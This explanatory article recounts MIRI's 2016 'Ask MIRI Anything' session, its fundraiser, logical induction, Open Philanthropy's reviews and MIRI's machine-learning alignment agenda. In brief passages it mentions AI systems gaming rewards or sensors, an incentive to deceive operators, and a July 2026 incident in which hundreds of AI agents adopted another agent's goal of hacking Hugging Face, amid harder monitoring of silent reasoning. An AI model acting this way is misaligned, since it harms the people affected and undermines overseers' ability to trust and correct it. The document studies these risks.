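# MIRI's October 2016 "Ask MIRI Anything" session on the Effective Altruism Forum

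## What was the 2016 session, and who spoke for MIRI?

"Ask MIRI Anything" was a public, written question-and-answer session that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) held on the Effective Altruism Forum on 12 October 2016. MIRI is a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, whose researchers were then working on the theory of how to make very capable AI systems safe. The forum is a website for people who use evidence and argument to try to work out how to do the most good with their money and careers. Readers asked about thirty questions, on topics including mathematical logic, the arrival of human-level AI and the minds of animals. Five people from MIRI answered all but three.

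MIRI (2016) announced the session on its blog on 11 October and opened the thread the same day, so that questions could collect overnight. At 10:04 the next morning, Pacific time, MIRI (2016) added a line to the opening post to say that the team had arrived. At 10:55 in the evening it added another, thanking the questioners and promising a few more answers the next day. (In a notice on LessWrong, a related discussion site, MIRI (2016) dated the session to Wednesday 11 October. The Wednesday was the 12th.)

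Nate Soares had held a similar session alone in June 2015, which he announced in *I am Nate Soares, AMA!* ("ask me anything") in his second week as MIRI's executive director. In 2016, four colleagues joined him. Malo Bourgon was chief operating officer and later became chief executive. Rob Bensinger managed research communications. Jessica Taylor, a research fellow, was the main author of MIRI's new research programme on machine learning, while Soares was the main author of the older programme, the 2014 "agent foundations" agenda on the mathematics of ideal reasoning and decision-making. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen was a research associate.

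Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI and remains its best-known writer, was not among the five people MIRI named beforehand, and he wrote none of the answers. His views appear in the thread only where colleagues reported them, which they did on a few points. For instance, Bensinger told a questioner that Yudkowsky thinks relatively few animal species have subjective experience. Bensinger added that he and others at MIRI think more species do.

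### MIRI in 2016

Yudkowsky and others founded MIRI in 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. Its main worry is artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI system that can reason and act across most domains at or above human level. In a companion post to the session, *MIRI Update and Fundraising Case*, Soares gave MIRI's case for that worry in four steps. First, people will probably fail to give an advanced AI system a goal that exactly matches what they want, because human values are too detailed to spell out and designers will have to approximate them. Second, a system with an approximate goal is likely to end up with incentives that conflict catastrophically with what people want. Third, such systems could become much more intelligent than humans, and so would probably win the conflict. Fourth, research should start early, because nobody can predict well when these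 systems will arrive and progress may speed up near the end.

That research is called alignment, which means making an AI system reliably pursue what its operators intend. The word was fairly new at the time. In a 2015 forum reply, collected in *All of So8res's Comments + Replies*, Soares (So8res) recalled that MIRI had asked the computer scientist Stuart Russell for ideas and settled on "AI alignment", which he thought was Russell's suggestion. Two other terms come up throughout the session. "Timelines" are estimates of how long it will be until AGI, or AI of comparable consequence, exists. Machine learning is the branch of AI in which a program improves at a task by adjusting itself to data instead of following rules written by a programmer. Deep learning, which does this with many-layered networks of simple numerical units, was already its leading method in 2016.

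For roughly its first decade, MIRI spent much of its effort persuading people that the problem was real. In 2013 it announced that it would do less outreach and more research, and one questioner asked how that had gone. Bensinger replied that the research half had gone well. Soares and Benya Fallenstein had joined as researchers in 2014, and Taylor, Patrick LaVictoire, Andrew Critch and Scott Garrabrant in 2015. Bensinger guessed that MIRI now spent about six hours on research for each hour on outreach. The total amount of outreach was, if anything, rising, but staff spent more of that time talking with AI groups and preparing collaborations, and less of it spreading the basic idea to intellectuals and futurists. Researchers at OpenAI, Google, Berkeley and Oxford were also taking up safety by then, and Bensinger thought they were often better placed than MIRI to persuade sceptics.

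MIRI was small, and its researchers, unlike those in a university department, did not teach, supervise students or sit on councils. Bourgon said the operations staff formatted and submitted the researchers' papers, did as much of the grant-writing as they could, booked travel and provided food. He said full-time staff averaged 40 to 50 hours a week, depending on the month, but put little weight on the figure because researchers also have ideas away from their desks. Garrabrant, for example, had thought of MIRI's biggest recent result on his walk to work. Someone asked through Facebook whether MIRI had considered hiring a senior mathematician to supervise the younger ones. Soares answered that it had, but decided against it because the bottleneck was technical writing rather than supervision. He appealed for good writers more than once in the thread.

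MIRI framed the session with three pieces of news from the preceding year. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016), which Soares and Taylor co-wrote, had described an algorithm that gives sensible probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or refuted them. Half of the research team had started work on the machine learning agenda that Taylor led. MIRI's *October 2016 Newsletter* (2016) reported a one-year grant of $500,000 from Open Philanthropy, a large grant-maker that had also reviewed MIRI's research and found a good deal to criticise.

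### The fundraiser

The session was also part of MIRI's only fundraiser of 2016, which ran from 16 September to 31 October. The thread's opening post listed questions about "our future plans and funding gap" as one of its purposes. In a companion post, Soares wrote that MIRI expected to spend about $1.75 million in 2016, up from $1.65 million in 2015 and $950,000 in 2014. That paid for seven technical research staff (six research fellows and one assistant research fellow, a more junior, fixed-term post) and seven research contractors. Soares didn't count himself, because his main job was administrative, or Katja Grace, who ran AI Impacts, a forecasting project with separate funding.

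He wanted MIRI to grow to 13 to 17 technical researchers, at a cost of perhaps $3–4 million a year, and then stop growing if it could hold two years' expenses in reserve at that size. Two associates, Abram Demski and Mihály Bárász, had already agreed to join full-time. Both would work mainly on agent foundations, so Bourgon hoped the next couple of recruits would work on machine learning.

Soares expected MIRI's 2017 budget to be $2–2.2 million, and he set three targets for the fundraiser. MIRI began the fundraiser with enough money to cover about 14 months of expenses.

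| Target | Amount | What Soares expected it to allow |
|---|---|---|
| Basic | $750,000 | Planned growth, with some caution |
| Growth | $1,000,000 | Riskier bets on hiring and new programmes |
| Stretch | $1,250,000 | Faster growth than expected, with at least a year's money still in reserve |

MIRI missed its first fundraising target. By the end of the fundraiser, 251 donors had given $589,248, about $160,000 short, though gifts in November and December made up the difference. It was still MIRI's second-biggest fundraiser.

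Fundraising had looked much worse for most of October. With four days left, Soares counted only about $384,000, so roughly a third of the final sum arrived in those last days. He gave that figure in a reply to Gregory Lewis, a forum member who had missed the session and raised his doubts about MIRI under the companion post. Soares wrote that Open Philanthropy had expected its grant to raise MIRI's 2016 income from $1.6–2 million to $2.1–2.5 million, but income from everyone else stood at about $1.02 million. He worried that some donors now expected Open Philanthropy to provide all of MIRI's funding, or had taken its review as a hint to give less. Lewis thought a careful, mixed review from a respected funder might have made people less enthusiastic about MIRI, but he also allowed that donors might be waiting to see whether others would give first. The late donations fit that last explanation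 fairly well but don't rule out the others, and Soares had said earlier that a few regular donors were giving less than usual that year.

### Weighing the answers

The people answering for MIRI were also asking many of their readers for money, in the fourth week of a fundraiser that was behind, which is a reason for some caution about their optimism. But they volunteered a fair amount that a fundraiser would normally leave out. When a reader with college mathematics asked how to judge MIRI's work, Bensinger listed evidence on both sides, including that Open Philanthropy's reviewers had found some of the preliminary results unimpressive and that no leading decision theorist had given MIRI's work on decision theory a significant public endorsement. Asked for the year's biggest mistake, Soares said that MIRI had probably spent too much time writing up results and proposals, and that he had explained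 MIRI's reasoning badly to Open Philanthropy. Bourgon said he had failed to delegate after becoming chief operating officer, which had set several projects back by months.

The audience also shaped the discussion. One questioner asked why MIRI had not held the session on Reddit, where far more people would have seen it. Bensinger replied that a Reddit session would have had to cover more basic background, whereas effective altruists share much of MIRI's knowledge and many of its priorities. Few people in the thread question whether advanced AI is dangerous at all, and the hard questions are mostly about whether MIRI's particular research would help.

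The answers were individual views rather than MIRI policy. Soares said his account of the disagreement with Open Philanthropy was his own perspective and not a consensus of either organisation, and Bensinger said there was no "consensus MIRI view" on animal minds. Soares also said the two research agendas reflected "some legitimate differences in intuition and perspective" among their authors. The answers were also written quickly. Five people dealt with 27 questions, most of them within about thirteen hours. Taylor, who gave numerical forecasts of how other researchers would receive *Logical Induction*, warned that she had little practice at forecasting and might be miscalibrated.

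Who wrote each answer therefore matters, but some copies of the thread leave the names out. The forum's lists of each member's comments settle most of the doubtful cases. Soares's comments are listed under So8res, Taylor's in *All of Jessica_Taylor's Comments + Replies*, and Benson-Tilsen's in *All of TsviBT's Comments + Replies*. Bensinger's and Bourgon's names appear on their answers in the thread itself. The counts below add up to more than 27 because several questions drew more than one reply.

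| Who answered | Questions | Main subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Soares | 13 | Strategy, odds of success, Open Philanthropy, "provable" AI |
| Bensinger | 7 | Outreach, OpenAI, animals, whose values an AI should serve |
| Bourgon | 5 | Hiring, working life, how others would come to use MIRI's results |
| Taylor | 4 | Machine learning, the next 20 years of AI, forecasts about *Logical Induction* |
| Benson-Tilsen | 4 | Logical induction, "proving" friendliness, reasons to give up on MIRI |

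The table also shows that the evidence on some subjects is limited. Only Taylor directly answered how soon very capable AI might come, and only Bourgon directly answered what MIRI would do with a successful result. Neither claimed to be reporting a staff vote.

Three questions never got a reply. One reader noted that *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 paper by researchers at Google Brain, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley, separates accidents from misuse (deliberate harm done with AI), and asked how MIRI's plans dealt with misuse. Another asked what MIRI would do if it had credible evidence that Google would create AGI within five years. A third asked what it would do if strong AI were clearly a year away and the problem of making it friendly were still unsolved.

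Little can be inferred from the lack of replies, since the team had told readers that it had not reached some questions. Still, two of the three are about what MIRI would do if time ran short, and the thread has little else on that. Benson-Tilsen came closest when he described what would make him give up on MIRI. He would "probably do something different", which he did not specify, if MIRI's own research were going too slowly, academia and industry looked too hard to steer, and he thought "game-changing AI" was close enough. On misuse, the closest passage is in the companion post, where Soares hoped that people would one day use limited, well-aligned AI systems to prevent both accidents and misuse while humanity took its time over larger decisions. His hope was about the distant stages of the field, and it doesn't settle what MIRI itself would have done about misuse in 2016.

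## Why did MIRI put theory first, and what came of it?

In MIRI's companion post, Soares began his case for theory by considering the wide variety of possible AI systems smarter than humans. He thought that only a small share of these designs could be aligned, and that even fewer actually were. He wanted the first generally intelligent systems to be "alignable", but thought this was unlikely unless developers had a fairly principled understanding of how their systems reason and how that reasoning connects to the intended goals. The machine learning of 2016 didn't offer this understanding, so MIRI would try to supply ideas for more understandable techniques before anyone built AGI.

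Soares thought MIRI in particular should do this work because he didn't expect academia or industry to do some of the important theory by default. He said in the thread that he would think MIRI less important if someone convinced him that there were no such gaps, or that others would fill them by default. He did expect the wider research community to be better than MIRI at turning an alignable design into an aligned one, a task he thought might be just as hard.

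Most of this depends on the claim that alignment needs a principled understanding of reasoning, and Soares had hardly defended that claim in public by 2016. He admitted in a footnote that he had given no argument for it and promised to write more for people who didn't find it intuitive.

Taylor said in MIRI's thread that this outlook affected which problems MIRI chose. Most AI researchers ask how to build a practical system that achieves some outcome, but MIRI asked "if we had capability X, how would we achieve outcome Y?", where X might be unlimited computing power or an extremely powerful learning system. For example, a lawyer in the thread suggested that AI systems could learn human values from the huge body of existing law. Soares agreed that the law contains a lot of information about values, but MIRI's question was how to design a system that would reliably learn what its designers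 intended from such text. In a 2015 answer, Soares had suggested a simpler exercise, which was to imagine having vast computing power and wanting only to make as much diamond as possible, and then to work first on whatever one still wouldn't know how to do.

Faster computers won't solve a problem that remains even with unlimited computing power, which is a good reason to start with such problems. The drawback is that the solution may also need unlimited computing power.

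All this mathematics gave some readers the impression that MIRI wanted to prove AI systems safe, which Benson-Tilsen and Soares both denied. Benson-Tilsen, replying to a joke question about proving AIs friendly, said that MIRI sometimes used proofs to show that a proposal had flaws, but that the main challenge was to work out which properties a safe system should have. Soares said he wasn't sure what "provable AI" would even mean. MIRI did study systems that prove things as part of their own reasoning, but he doubted that developers could prove anything substantial about how well a real AGI would work, though he expected them to get some decent statistical guarantees.

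### The five problems

In his 2015 session Soares had named five big open problems, and he repeated them in 2016:

- how to reason well, given enough time, about mathematical claims that nobody has yet proved or refuted;
- how to identify the best available decision, given a model that predicts the world and a measure of how good each outcome is;
- how to learn about an environment from inside it;
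- how to find the things that a goal refers to within a realistic model of the world;
- how to reason about the behaviour of a smarter reasoner.

He had said he would be thrilled by serious progress on any of them within five years, and would lose confidence in MIRI's approach without results of that calibre. By October 2016 he thought logical induction was serious progress on two of the five, and maybe three. This was his own assessment, but he had stated the standard publicly beforehand.

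### How logical induction works

Ordinary probability theory can't describe uncertainty about mathematics. It requires that if A implies B, B must be at least as probable as A. If the 87,653rd digit of pi is a 7, then "1 + 1 = 2" implies that it is, because any statement implies a mathematical truth. An ideal reasoner must therefore be as sure of the digit as of 1 + 1 = 2, without doing any calculation. Garrabrant and colleagues wanted rules for a reasoner that needs to calculate the digit and hasn't finished.

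"Logical Induction" treats probabilities as prices in a market. Each mathematical sentence has a share worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of $0.75 stands for a probability of 75%. Prices can change every day, while a slow process of deduction adds to a list of proved theorems. Traders are programs that use past prices to decide what to buy and sell. They must be efficient, meaning that their running time on day n can grow no faster than some polynomial in n, such as n² or n³.

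A trader "exploits" the market if its possible losses are limited but its possible gains are not. These gains and losses are calculated by valuing the trader's shares in every way that the theorems proved so far allow. In *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*, Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017) summarized the definition by saying that a market is a logical inductor if no efficient trading strategy with finite risk tolerance earns unlimited profits from it over time.

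The digits of pi illustrate the rule. About one in ten claims of the form "this very distant digit of pi is a 7" is true. Suppose no efficient program can tell which. If the market keeps pricing these claims at $0.30, a trader can sell one share of each. It collects $0.30 a share and pays out $1 on one share in ten, or $0.10 a share on average. Its average gain is $0.20 a share, which adds up to about $200 after 1,000 sales and $200,000 after a million. The rule forbids this, so the price must fall. At $0.05, a buyer would gain an average of $0.05 a share, so the price must rise. In the long run it has to approach $0.10. (The trader in the proof also limits how many unsettled shares it holds, because a bad run could otherwise cause unlimited losses.) Once a digit is known, the price of the claim about it goes to $0 or $1.

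The paper's main result is an algorithm that satisfies the definition. It relies on the fact that if a trader's orders change smoothly with the price, there is some set of prices at which the trader won't trade. The algorithm simulates a growing collection of traders, keeps each within a budget, adds their orders together, and looks for prices at which the combined trader can't make unlimited gains.

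Garrabrant and colleagues listed 17 properties that earlier writers had wanted from good reasoning about mathematics. They designed the algorithm to have two of them, computability and resistance to exploitation, and proved that ten more follow. One of the ten concerns speed. Suppose a slow program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, but nobody can prove this in general. Running it on any one input would settle that case but might take years. A logical inductor's probabilities eventually reflect the pattern, so it gives each new case a probability near 1 long before the run could finish.

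### Trusting one's own reasoning

The paper's result on self-trust bears on Soares's fifth problem. An AI system that reasons by proof may have to decide whether to rely on conclusions that it, or a successor with the same axioms, will reach later. It cannot justify that reliance by proving that whatever it proves is true, because a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in the 1950s rules out such a proof.

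*Math for AI safety* (Levine, 2026) states Löb's theorem for Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers. For any sentence, if the axioms prove "if this sentence is provable, then it is true", then they prove the sentence itself. If a system could prove this "if provable, then true" statement for every sentence, it could prove it for "0 = 1". By Löb's theorem, it would then also prove 0 = 1, which would make it inconsistent. A consistent system therefore can't prove that everything it proves is true.

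Benson-Tilsen explained in the thread that logical induction avoids this by replacing "proves" with "assigns high probability to", and "true" with "probably true". Roughly, a logical inductor's probability for a claim, given that it will later assign the claim a probability above 95%, is at least about 95%.

Probabilities alone wouldn't be enough, because they have paradoxes of their own. One example is the sentence "The price of this sentence on day n is below 50 cents." It is true if the price is below 50 cents, so everyone should buy, and false otherwise, so everyone should sell. If traders could switch from buying to selling at exactly 50 cents, there would be no stable price. But their orders have to change smoothly with the price, so at some price they neither buy nor sell. Over a long sequence of such sentences, the prices get so close to 50 cents that no efficient trader can tell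 which side of it they will fall on.

The self-trust theorem needs the same blurring. Its condition, that the later price is above some level, takes effect gradually over a narrow range of prices. With a sharp cut-off the theorem would be false, because a later price of 50 cents or more would show that the paradoxical sentence was false. The result avoids Löb's theorem because it provides only approximate trust in the long run and allows doubt about paradoxes.

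"Logical Induction" called its algorithm "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". The algorithm uses computing power very inefficiently, it can't choose which questions are worth thinking about, and most of its guarantees give little information about how soon the prices become reasonable. Soares said in the thread that the result had raised his confidence in MIRI's mathematical intuitions and in its way of approaching big, vague problems. But he described it as one step, "not a tool for aligning AI systems on the object level", and not very useful by itself.

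### Open Philanthropy's review and a lost bet

Open Philanthropy's 2016 review covered four papers and logical induction, a result MIRI had not yet written up when the review finished. All were from the agent foundations agenda. Four technical advisers (Paul Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, Christopher Olah and Dario Amodei) and eight outside academics reviewed the papers. Daniel Dewey, who ran Open Philanthropy's work on AI risk, spent about 100 hours trying to understand the agenda. Only he and Christiano reviewed logical induction, after MIRI presented it to them in person.

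Reviewers mostly found the work "technically nontrivial, but unimpressive", and Open Philanthropy compared the total output to what a bright graduate student might produce in one to three years without a supervisor. One paper, on a proof system that can reason about itself, was an exception. The advisers also doubted that solving MIRI's problems would reduce the risk much. They strongly agreed that the work was especially unlikely to help if deep learning led to transformative AI (AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did) within 20 years. Ten years later, deep learning still underlies the leading systems, so this objection looks stronger now.

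Open Philanthropy therefore gave MIRI $500,000 rather than $1.5 million a year for two years. It still made a grant partly because it was unsure of its own assessment, and partly because MIRI had described the alignment problem in depth when very few others were paying attention to it. It also noted that Christiano, who had thought about these questions the longest, tended to be the most optimistic of its advisers about MIRI's work.

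Gregory Lewis thought the review was damning. The quality of the results worried him more than the choice of topics, since a variety of approaches seemed sensible to him. Soares replied that two of the papers contained easy proofs, one of which had taken less than a week. He said the papers were valuable because they showed a conflict between two obvious ways of reasoning about unproved claims, one based on logical links between claims and the other on statistical patterns among similar claims. Seeing that these were separate abilities had been a key step towards logical induction. Soares had told Open Philanthropy in advance that he saw only an 8% chance that outside reviewers would think one of the papers good on its own, and a 20% chance for the other.

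Dewey had asked which specific failure of an advanced AI system each piece of theory would prevent. Soares tried to answer, and later wished he had said that MIRI mostly didn't choose its research that way. Lewis wasn't persuaded. He wrote that if someone as well informed and sympathetic as Dewey couldn't see the value after 100 hours, then MIRI looked "more like a mystical tradition than a research group". He had a point, because outsiders have few ways to check the value of research that doesn't target a particular failure, even though it may still be useful.

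Lewis had also bet the researcher Carl Shulman $1,000 at even odds that Open Philanthropy would not think better of MIRI's research in its next review. Lewis lost, and Shulman had the money sent to MIRI. Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute General Support 2017* (2017) describes a grant of $3.75 million over three years. MIRI's *A major grant from the Open Philanthropy Project* (2017) quotes a reason Open Philanthropy gave: a machine learning researcher with an outstanding reputation and an interest in AI safety had written a very positive review of logical induction. Before that, Open Philanthropy had found nobody with comparable standing who was as excited about MIRI's technical work.

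The new review came from one person, but it was good evidence that logical induction was high-quality work. It didn't show whether the work would make AI safer, which Open Philanthropy had also doubted. When Open Philanthropy granted another $2,652,500 over two years in 2019, it wrote that it saw the basic pros and cons much as before. In 2020 it made a larger grant, which it lists at $7,703,750.

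### The disagreement with Christiano

Christiano, then at OpenAI, had worked with MIRI for years. Soares said in the thread that he thought it would be very hard to align an AI system without a correct, principled theory of how it reasons abstractly, and that Christiano was more hopeful. Both saw this disagreement as a central reason they worked on different projects, though Soares believed that some of Open Philanthropy's other advisers had different objections.

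Soares was right to worry that AI could become very capable before people understood how it reasons. As of September 2026, according to Levine, even the engineers who design an AI system can often follow its thinking only by reading the text it produces while working through a problem. Investigators relied on such text after hundreds of AI agents took up another agent's goal of hacking the website Hugging Face in July 2026. Newer models can increasingly reason without writing anything down, which makes this monitoring harder.

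It's less clear whether people can align such systems anyway. The July investigation gives Christiano's side some support, since partial understanding turned out to be useful. Control is harder, and Levine says activation steering, the current technique for adjusting a model's behaviour while it runs, is often brittle and unreliable. Nobody has yet shown that such methods are enough for systems much more capable than people, which are the systems Soares had in mind.

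### From AIXI to the 2017 research programme

Soares had also set MIRI the "very ambitious" goal of a "fully naturalized AIXI by 2020". AIXI is the computer scientist Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal agent. It considers every computable explanation of what it has observed, gives simpler explanations more weight, and picks the actions with the highest expected reward. It would need infinite computing power, and it stands outside the world it acts on. A naturalized version would be part of its world, and would have to reason about itself and about other agents as powerful as itself. Soares thought logical induction and reflective oracles were promising steps towards one. Reflective oracles, another MIRI framework, let idealised agents reason about agents like themselves.

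MIRI didn't reach this goal. By 2018 its researchers were describing the remaining problems as "embedded agency", the study of reasoners that have no clear boundary with their environment, are smaller than it, must reason about themselves, and may have parts that work against each other. In a 2018 update signed Nate, Soares and colleagues wrote that solutions to such problems wouldn't directly show how to build an aligned AGI. The aim was to remove confusion so that later developers could see the problem clearly. Soares compared this to infinity, which hopelessly confused even the best mathematicians of 1700 but which a student can now learn to handle.

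The same update described the research programme MIRI had begun in 2017, based on ideas from Fallenstein, Yudkowsky and Soares. Its most ambitious aim was to replace gradient descent, the procedure behind deep learning, which repeatedly adjusts a network's numbers to reduce its errors. MIRI wanted an equally general method that people could understand and align from the start. The team tested its ideas by writing software, much of it in the language Haskell, so it could use good engineers as well as the unusual kind of mathematician it had needed before. Soares didn't expect the new methods to classify pictures of cats any time soon, but he was confident about the programme's prospects and wrote that "none of us expect this research to die soon".

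Two years later he wrote that it had "largely failed". In MIRI (2020), he explained that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope left to keep it as their main project, partly because it was moving too slowly given how soon AGI might arrive. He couldn't tell whether MIRI had done the work badly, the problem was too hard, or the underlying theory was wrong. Outsiders are even less able to tell, because MIRI kept most of the details private. Some staff left, some tried to rescue parts of the programme, and others moved to new experiments.

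Agent foundations research had continued alongside it. In 2020 Garrabrant published Cartesian frames, a model in which the line between an agent and its environment depends on how one divides up a situation. Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel developed infra-Bayesianism, which deals with reasoners whose hypotheses may not include the true one. Demski wrote a new explanation of logical induction and the change in perspective he thought it called for.

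Researchers outside MIRI still use some of the earlier theory. Levine recommends it to mathematicians as a way to study how AI agents might cooperate. The main example is FairBot, a program from a paper by Bárász, Christiano, Fallenstein, Yudkowsky and two others, which cooperates with another program only if it can prove that the other will cooperate with it. Two FairBots will cooperate even though each one's decision depends on the other's. They can verify that if a proof of their mutual cooperation exists, they will find it and cooperate, and by Löb's theorem such a proof does exist. Duclaux and colleagues have since checked arguments of this kind by computer. Levine suggests logical induction as a precise way for an agent to form and update a probability that an unfamiliar program will cooperate when it has no proof yet.

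## How soon did MIRI expect AGI, and why did it take up machine learning?

One questioner raised Open Philanthropy's main doubt with MIRI. Open Philanthropy thought there was more than a 10% chance of transformative AI within 20 years, by about 2036. The questioner asked whether MIRI agreed, what signs would show that such AI was near, and how MIRI's research would matter if it did come that soon, perhaps from scaled-up deep learning.

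Taylor answered in MIRI's thread that she shared Open Philanthropy's view of the probability. She gave four signposts to watch:

- how well current algorithms do on tasks that need various abilities;
- how much of that performance depends on programmers tweaking the system for each task;
- how much better hardware is likely to improve performance;
- whether many credible AI researchers think transformative AI is close.

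She replied that MIRI had designed its new agenda with deep learning in mind. She and her colleagues had asked what research they would do if they knew that the technology for AGI would exist in about 20 years and would resemble the deep learning of 2016. Much of the resulting work was about "task-directed" AGI, which carries out particular tasks within limits its designers can set, for instance by keeping it from improving itself.

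None of this means that Taylor expected AGI by 2036, because a research group can sensibly prepare for something it thinks has a one in ten chance of happening. Soares was even less specific in MIRI's companion post, where he wrote that AI smarter than humans "could be 15 years away, or 150 years" (2031 or 2166). He was illustrating how hard the date is to predict, and gave no probabilities.

In an answer about OpenAI, Bensinger said that more money for cutting-edge AI research brings AGI closer, so MIRI was putting a little more effort into research that would be useful if AGI came soon.

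### The case for working on machine learning

Another questioner asked why MIRI's new agenda included machine learning, even though MIRI said it chose research that the existing AI community was less likely to do.

Taylor replied that the topics MIRI had chosen were still quite neglected. She admitted that other people might get to some of them anyway, perhaps much later, and called this a legitimate objection, but she thought other considerations outweighed it. She argued that if AGI comes soon, the world will have done less safety research by then, so work aimed at that case is more neglected. She added that machine learning systems are easier to think about because they are concrete, and that good early papers could give later researchers something to build on. She also said she would have found it hard to think about alignment at all without thinking about how to train a system to do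 good things using feedback.

The argument about total research is the strongest of these, and it holds even if short timelines are unlikely. If AGI is 60 years away, other researchers have decades to take up whatever MIRI leaves undone, but they may not have enough time if it's 20 years away.

Around March 2016, Taylor came to think that safety researchers should spend more time on machine learning. At about the same time, some other researchers began to expect AGI sooner. Taylor discussed her view with Soares, Yudkowsky, Christiano and others, then drew up a list of problems. In an August strategy update by Soares, MIRI (2016) announced that it would devote about half of its research effort to the machine learning agenda.

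### The eight problems

*Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, by Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, addressed two difficulties: people find it hard to write down an objective that captures everything they want, and a capable system with a slightly wrong objective may do a lot of damage. For example, researchers might ask a system to plan a search for a cure for Parkinson's disease. They would be happy with a plan to rent computers and look through possible remedies, but not with a plan to build so many robotic laboratories that the laboratories harm the biosphere.

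Greater ability can make this worse. A program that learns a video game by maximizing its score may find a glitch that gives it endless points, and a cleverer program is more likely to find one. The eight problems were:

1. **Inductive ambiguity identification:** getting a system to notice when its training data doesn't settle a case, and to ask a person.
2. **Robust human imitation:** training a system to imitate people doing complex and difficult tasks.
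3. **Informed oversight:** training a system to help an overseer judge its work, for instance by pointing out plagiarism in a story it has written.
4. **Generalizable environmental goals:** giving a system goals about the world instead of about its sensors, so that it puts a real sandwich in the room and not a picture of one in front of the camera.
5. **Conservative concepts:** teaching a system concepts that leave out bizarre cases, so that it doesn't make a minuscule screwdriver because small ones are cheaper.
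6. **Impact measures:** penalizing large side effects without also penalizing the intended results.
7. **Mild optimization:** getting a system to achieve its goal fairly well and then stop, instead of searching for the most extreme solution.
8. **Averting instrumental incentives:** removing the incentives that almost any goal creates to deceive the operators or compete for resources.

Several of these overlap with *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. Christiano, who co-wrote that paper, had suggested many of the initial ideas for MIRI's list. He and his co-authors concentrated on experiments with practical safety problems in existing machine learning. Taylor and her co-authors chose broader, less explored topics and spent less time on ways to extend existing research.

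They also required a solution to keep working for systems far more capable than any that existed in 2016, so it couldn't depend on the system failing to discover some fact or think of some strategy. They had in mind guarantees such as "after a certain period, the system makes zero significant mistakes".

### How a quantilizer works

The seventh problem is mild optimization. Suppose a trading program is meant to make money, and its most profitable plan would also crash the market. If the program always picks the plan with the highest expected profit, it will pick that one. Taylor had already proposed an alternative called a quantilizer, which MIRI's *New paper* (2015) explains.

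A quantilizer starts with a "base distribution", which gives a probability to every available action, such as the probability that a human trader would take it. The quantilizer ranks the actions by their expected success at achieving the goal, and keeps the top-ranked ones that together make up 10% of the total probability. It then picks one of these at random, in proportion to their original probabilities.

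The probabilities of the actions it keeps originally added up to 10% and must now add up to 100%, so each becomes ten times as likely as before. All other actions have a probability of zero. If a human trader would choose a market-crashing plan 1 time in 10,000, the quantilizer will therefore choose one at most 1 time in 1,000. This is true even if those plans are the most profitable, and the designers don't need to know which plans they are.

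The same reasoning applies to costs of any size, as long as no cost is negative. The quantilizer's expected cost is at most ten times that of choosing an action at random from the base distribution. If it chooses from the best 1% of actions, the limit is 100 times. Taylor proved that no other method with the same limit on cost can be expected to do better at the goal. *When to use quantilization*, a later explanation on LessWrong, treats the fraction as adjustable. At one extreme, the system keeps all the actions and imitates the base distribution. At the other, a pure optimizer has no limit on its expected cost.

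This guarantee depends on the base distribution. If human traders would crash the market 1 time in 50, the limit rises to 1 in 5. Taylor and her co-authors thought the main problem was to find a distribution in which a random action is safe but a random action from the top 1% will probably accomplish the task. The guarantee is much weaker for hard tasks. If only one human plan in a million would cure a disease, nearly all of the best 10% would fail. A quantilizer would have to choose from about the best millionth to have a good chance of success, and the limit on risk would then be a million times the original risk.

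Another weakness, which MIRI noted, is that ordinary quantilizers do badly in repeated games. A system that takes a 1 in 1,000 risk 1,000 times, independently, has about a 63% chance of at least one disaster. The human trader's chance over the same number of decisions would be about 10%.

Developers now use a related idea when they train language models on people's ratings of their answers. A commenter on *Explained simply: quantilizers* pointed out that they often add a penalty for moving too far from the original model. The commenter thought Taylor's more important contribution was her proof that quantilizing is the best choice when one has a safe policy to start from but knows almost nothing about the possible costs.

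The penalty also gives a weaker guarantee than a quantilizer. A quantilizer limits how many times more likely any action can become, while the penalty restrains only the average of the logarithm of that ratio across the model's answers. A model could have the same average as the quantilizer in the example and still raise the probability of one action from 1 in 10,000 to about 30%.

### What happened to the agenda

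Work on the agenda made little progress. In a personal account in 2017, Taylor wrote that she had developed some concrete ideas about inductive ambiguity, but that they now looked like a dead end. She wrote that she and her colleagues understood many of the other problems only slightly better than before, and still vaguely.

She thought the main reason was that the problems were very hard. She had chosen them because they seemed important and might be solvable, without a strong intuition that a solution existed. MIRI's researchers did have that intuition about logical uncertainty before they found logical induction. It was also unclear what would count as a solution to some of the machine learning problems. She wasn't sure that anyone could state the problem of environmental goals mathematically, which made it a poor fit for researchers who preferred theory to experiments.

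Taylor had also spent most of her time on other things. Around September 2016 she was working on logical induction, and in November and December she was trying to understand why Christiano and Yudkowsky disagreed. She thought this was mostly the right choice, but acknowledged that it made the official account of her role somewhat misleading. MIRI told potential donors in its opening post for the 2016 session that half of the research team had started work on the new agenda, which may have been true even though Taylor, who led the agenda, was mostly doing other work.

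Soares's own grades show the same shortfall. He predicted MIRI's progress in five areas and later graded it, on a scale from 1 ("limited") to 5 ("sizable"). MIRI's *2017 Updates and Strategy* (2017) gives these figures for 2016:

| Area | Predicted | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| Logical uncertainty and naturalized induction (reasoning about unproved mathematics, and learning about the world from inside it) | 5 | 5 |
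| Decision theory | 3 | 3 |
| Vingean reflection (reasoning about smarter reasoners) | 1 | 4 |
| Error tolerance (limiting the harm from a wrong objective) | 3 | 1 |
| Value specification (giving a system the right objective) | 3 | 2 |

Error tolerance and value specification, the machine learning agenda's main subjects, were the only areas that fell short of Soares's predictions. Vingean reflection exceeded his predictions by the widest margin, with most of the progress coming from probabilistic methods such as logical induction. Soares assigned the grades himself, and each reflects only the largest result in its area. But he had published his predictions in August 2016, and he is unlikely to have been trying to flatter the new agenda when he gave its main subjects a 1 and a 2. For 2017, he predicted a 1 in both areas.

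(A later review lists different predictions for 2016, with a 3 for each of the areas that had replaced the table's first and third rows. Soares's August 2016 post supports the figures in the table.)

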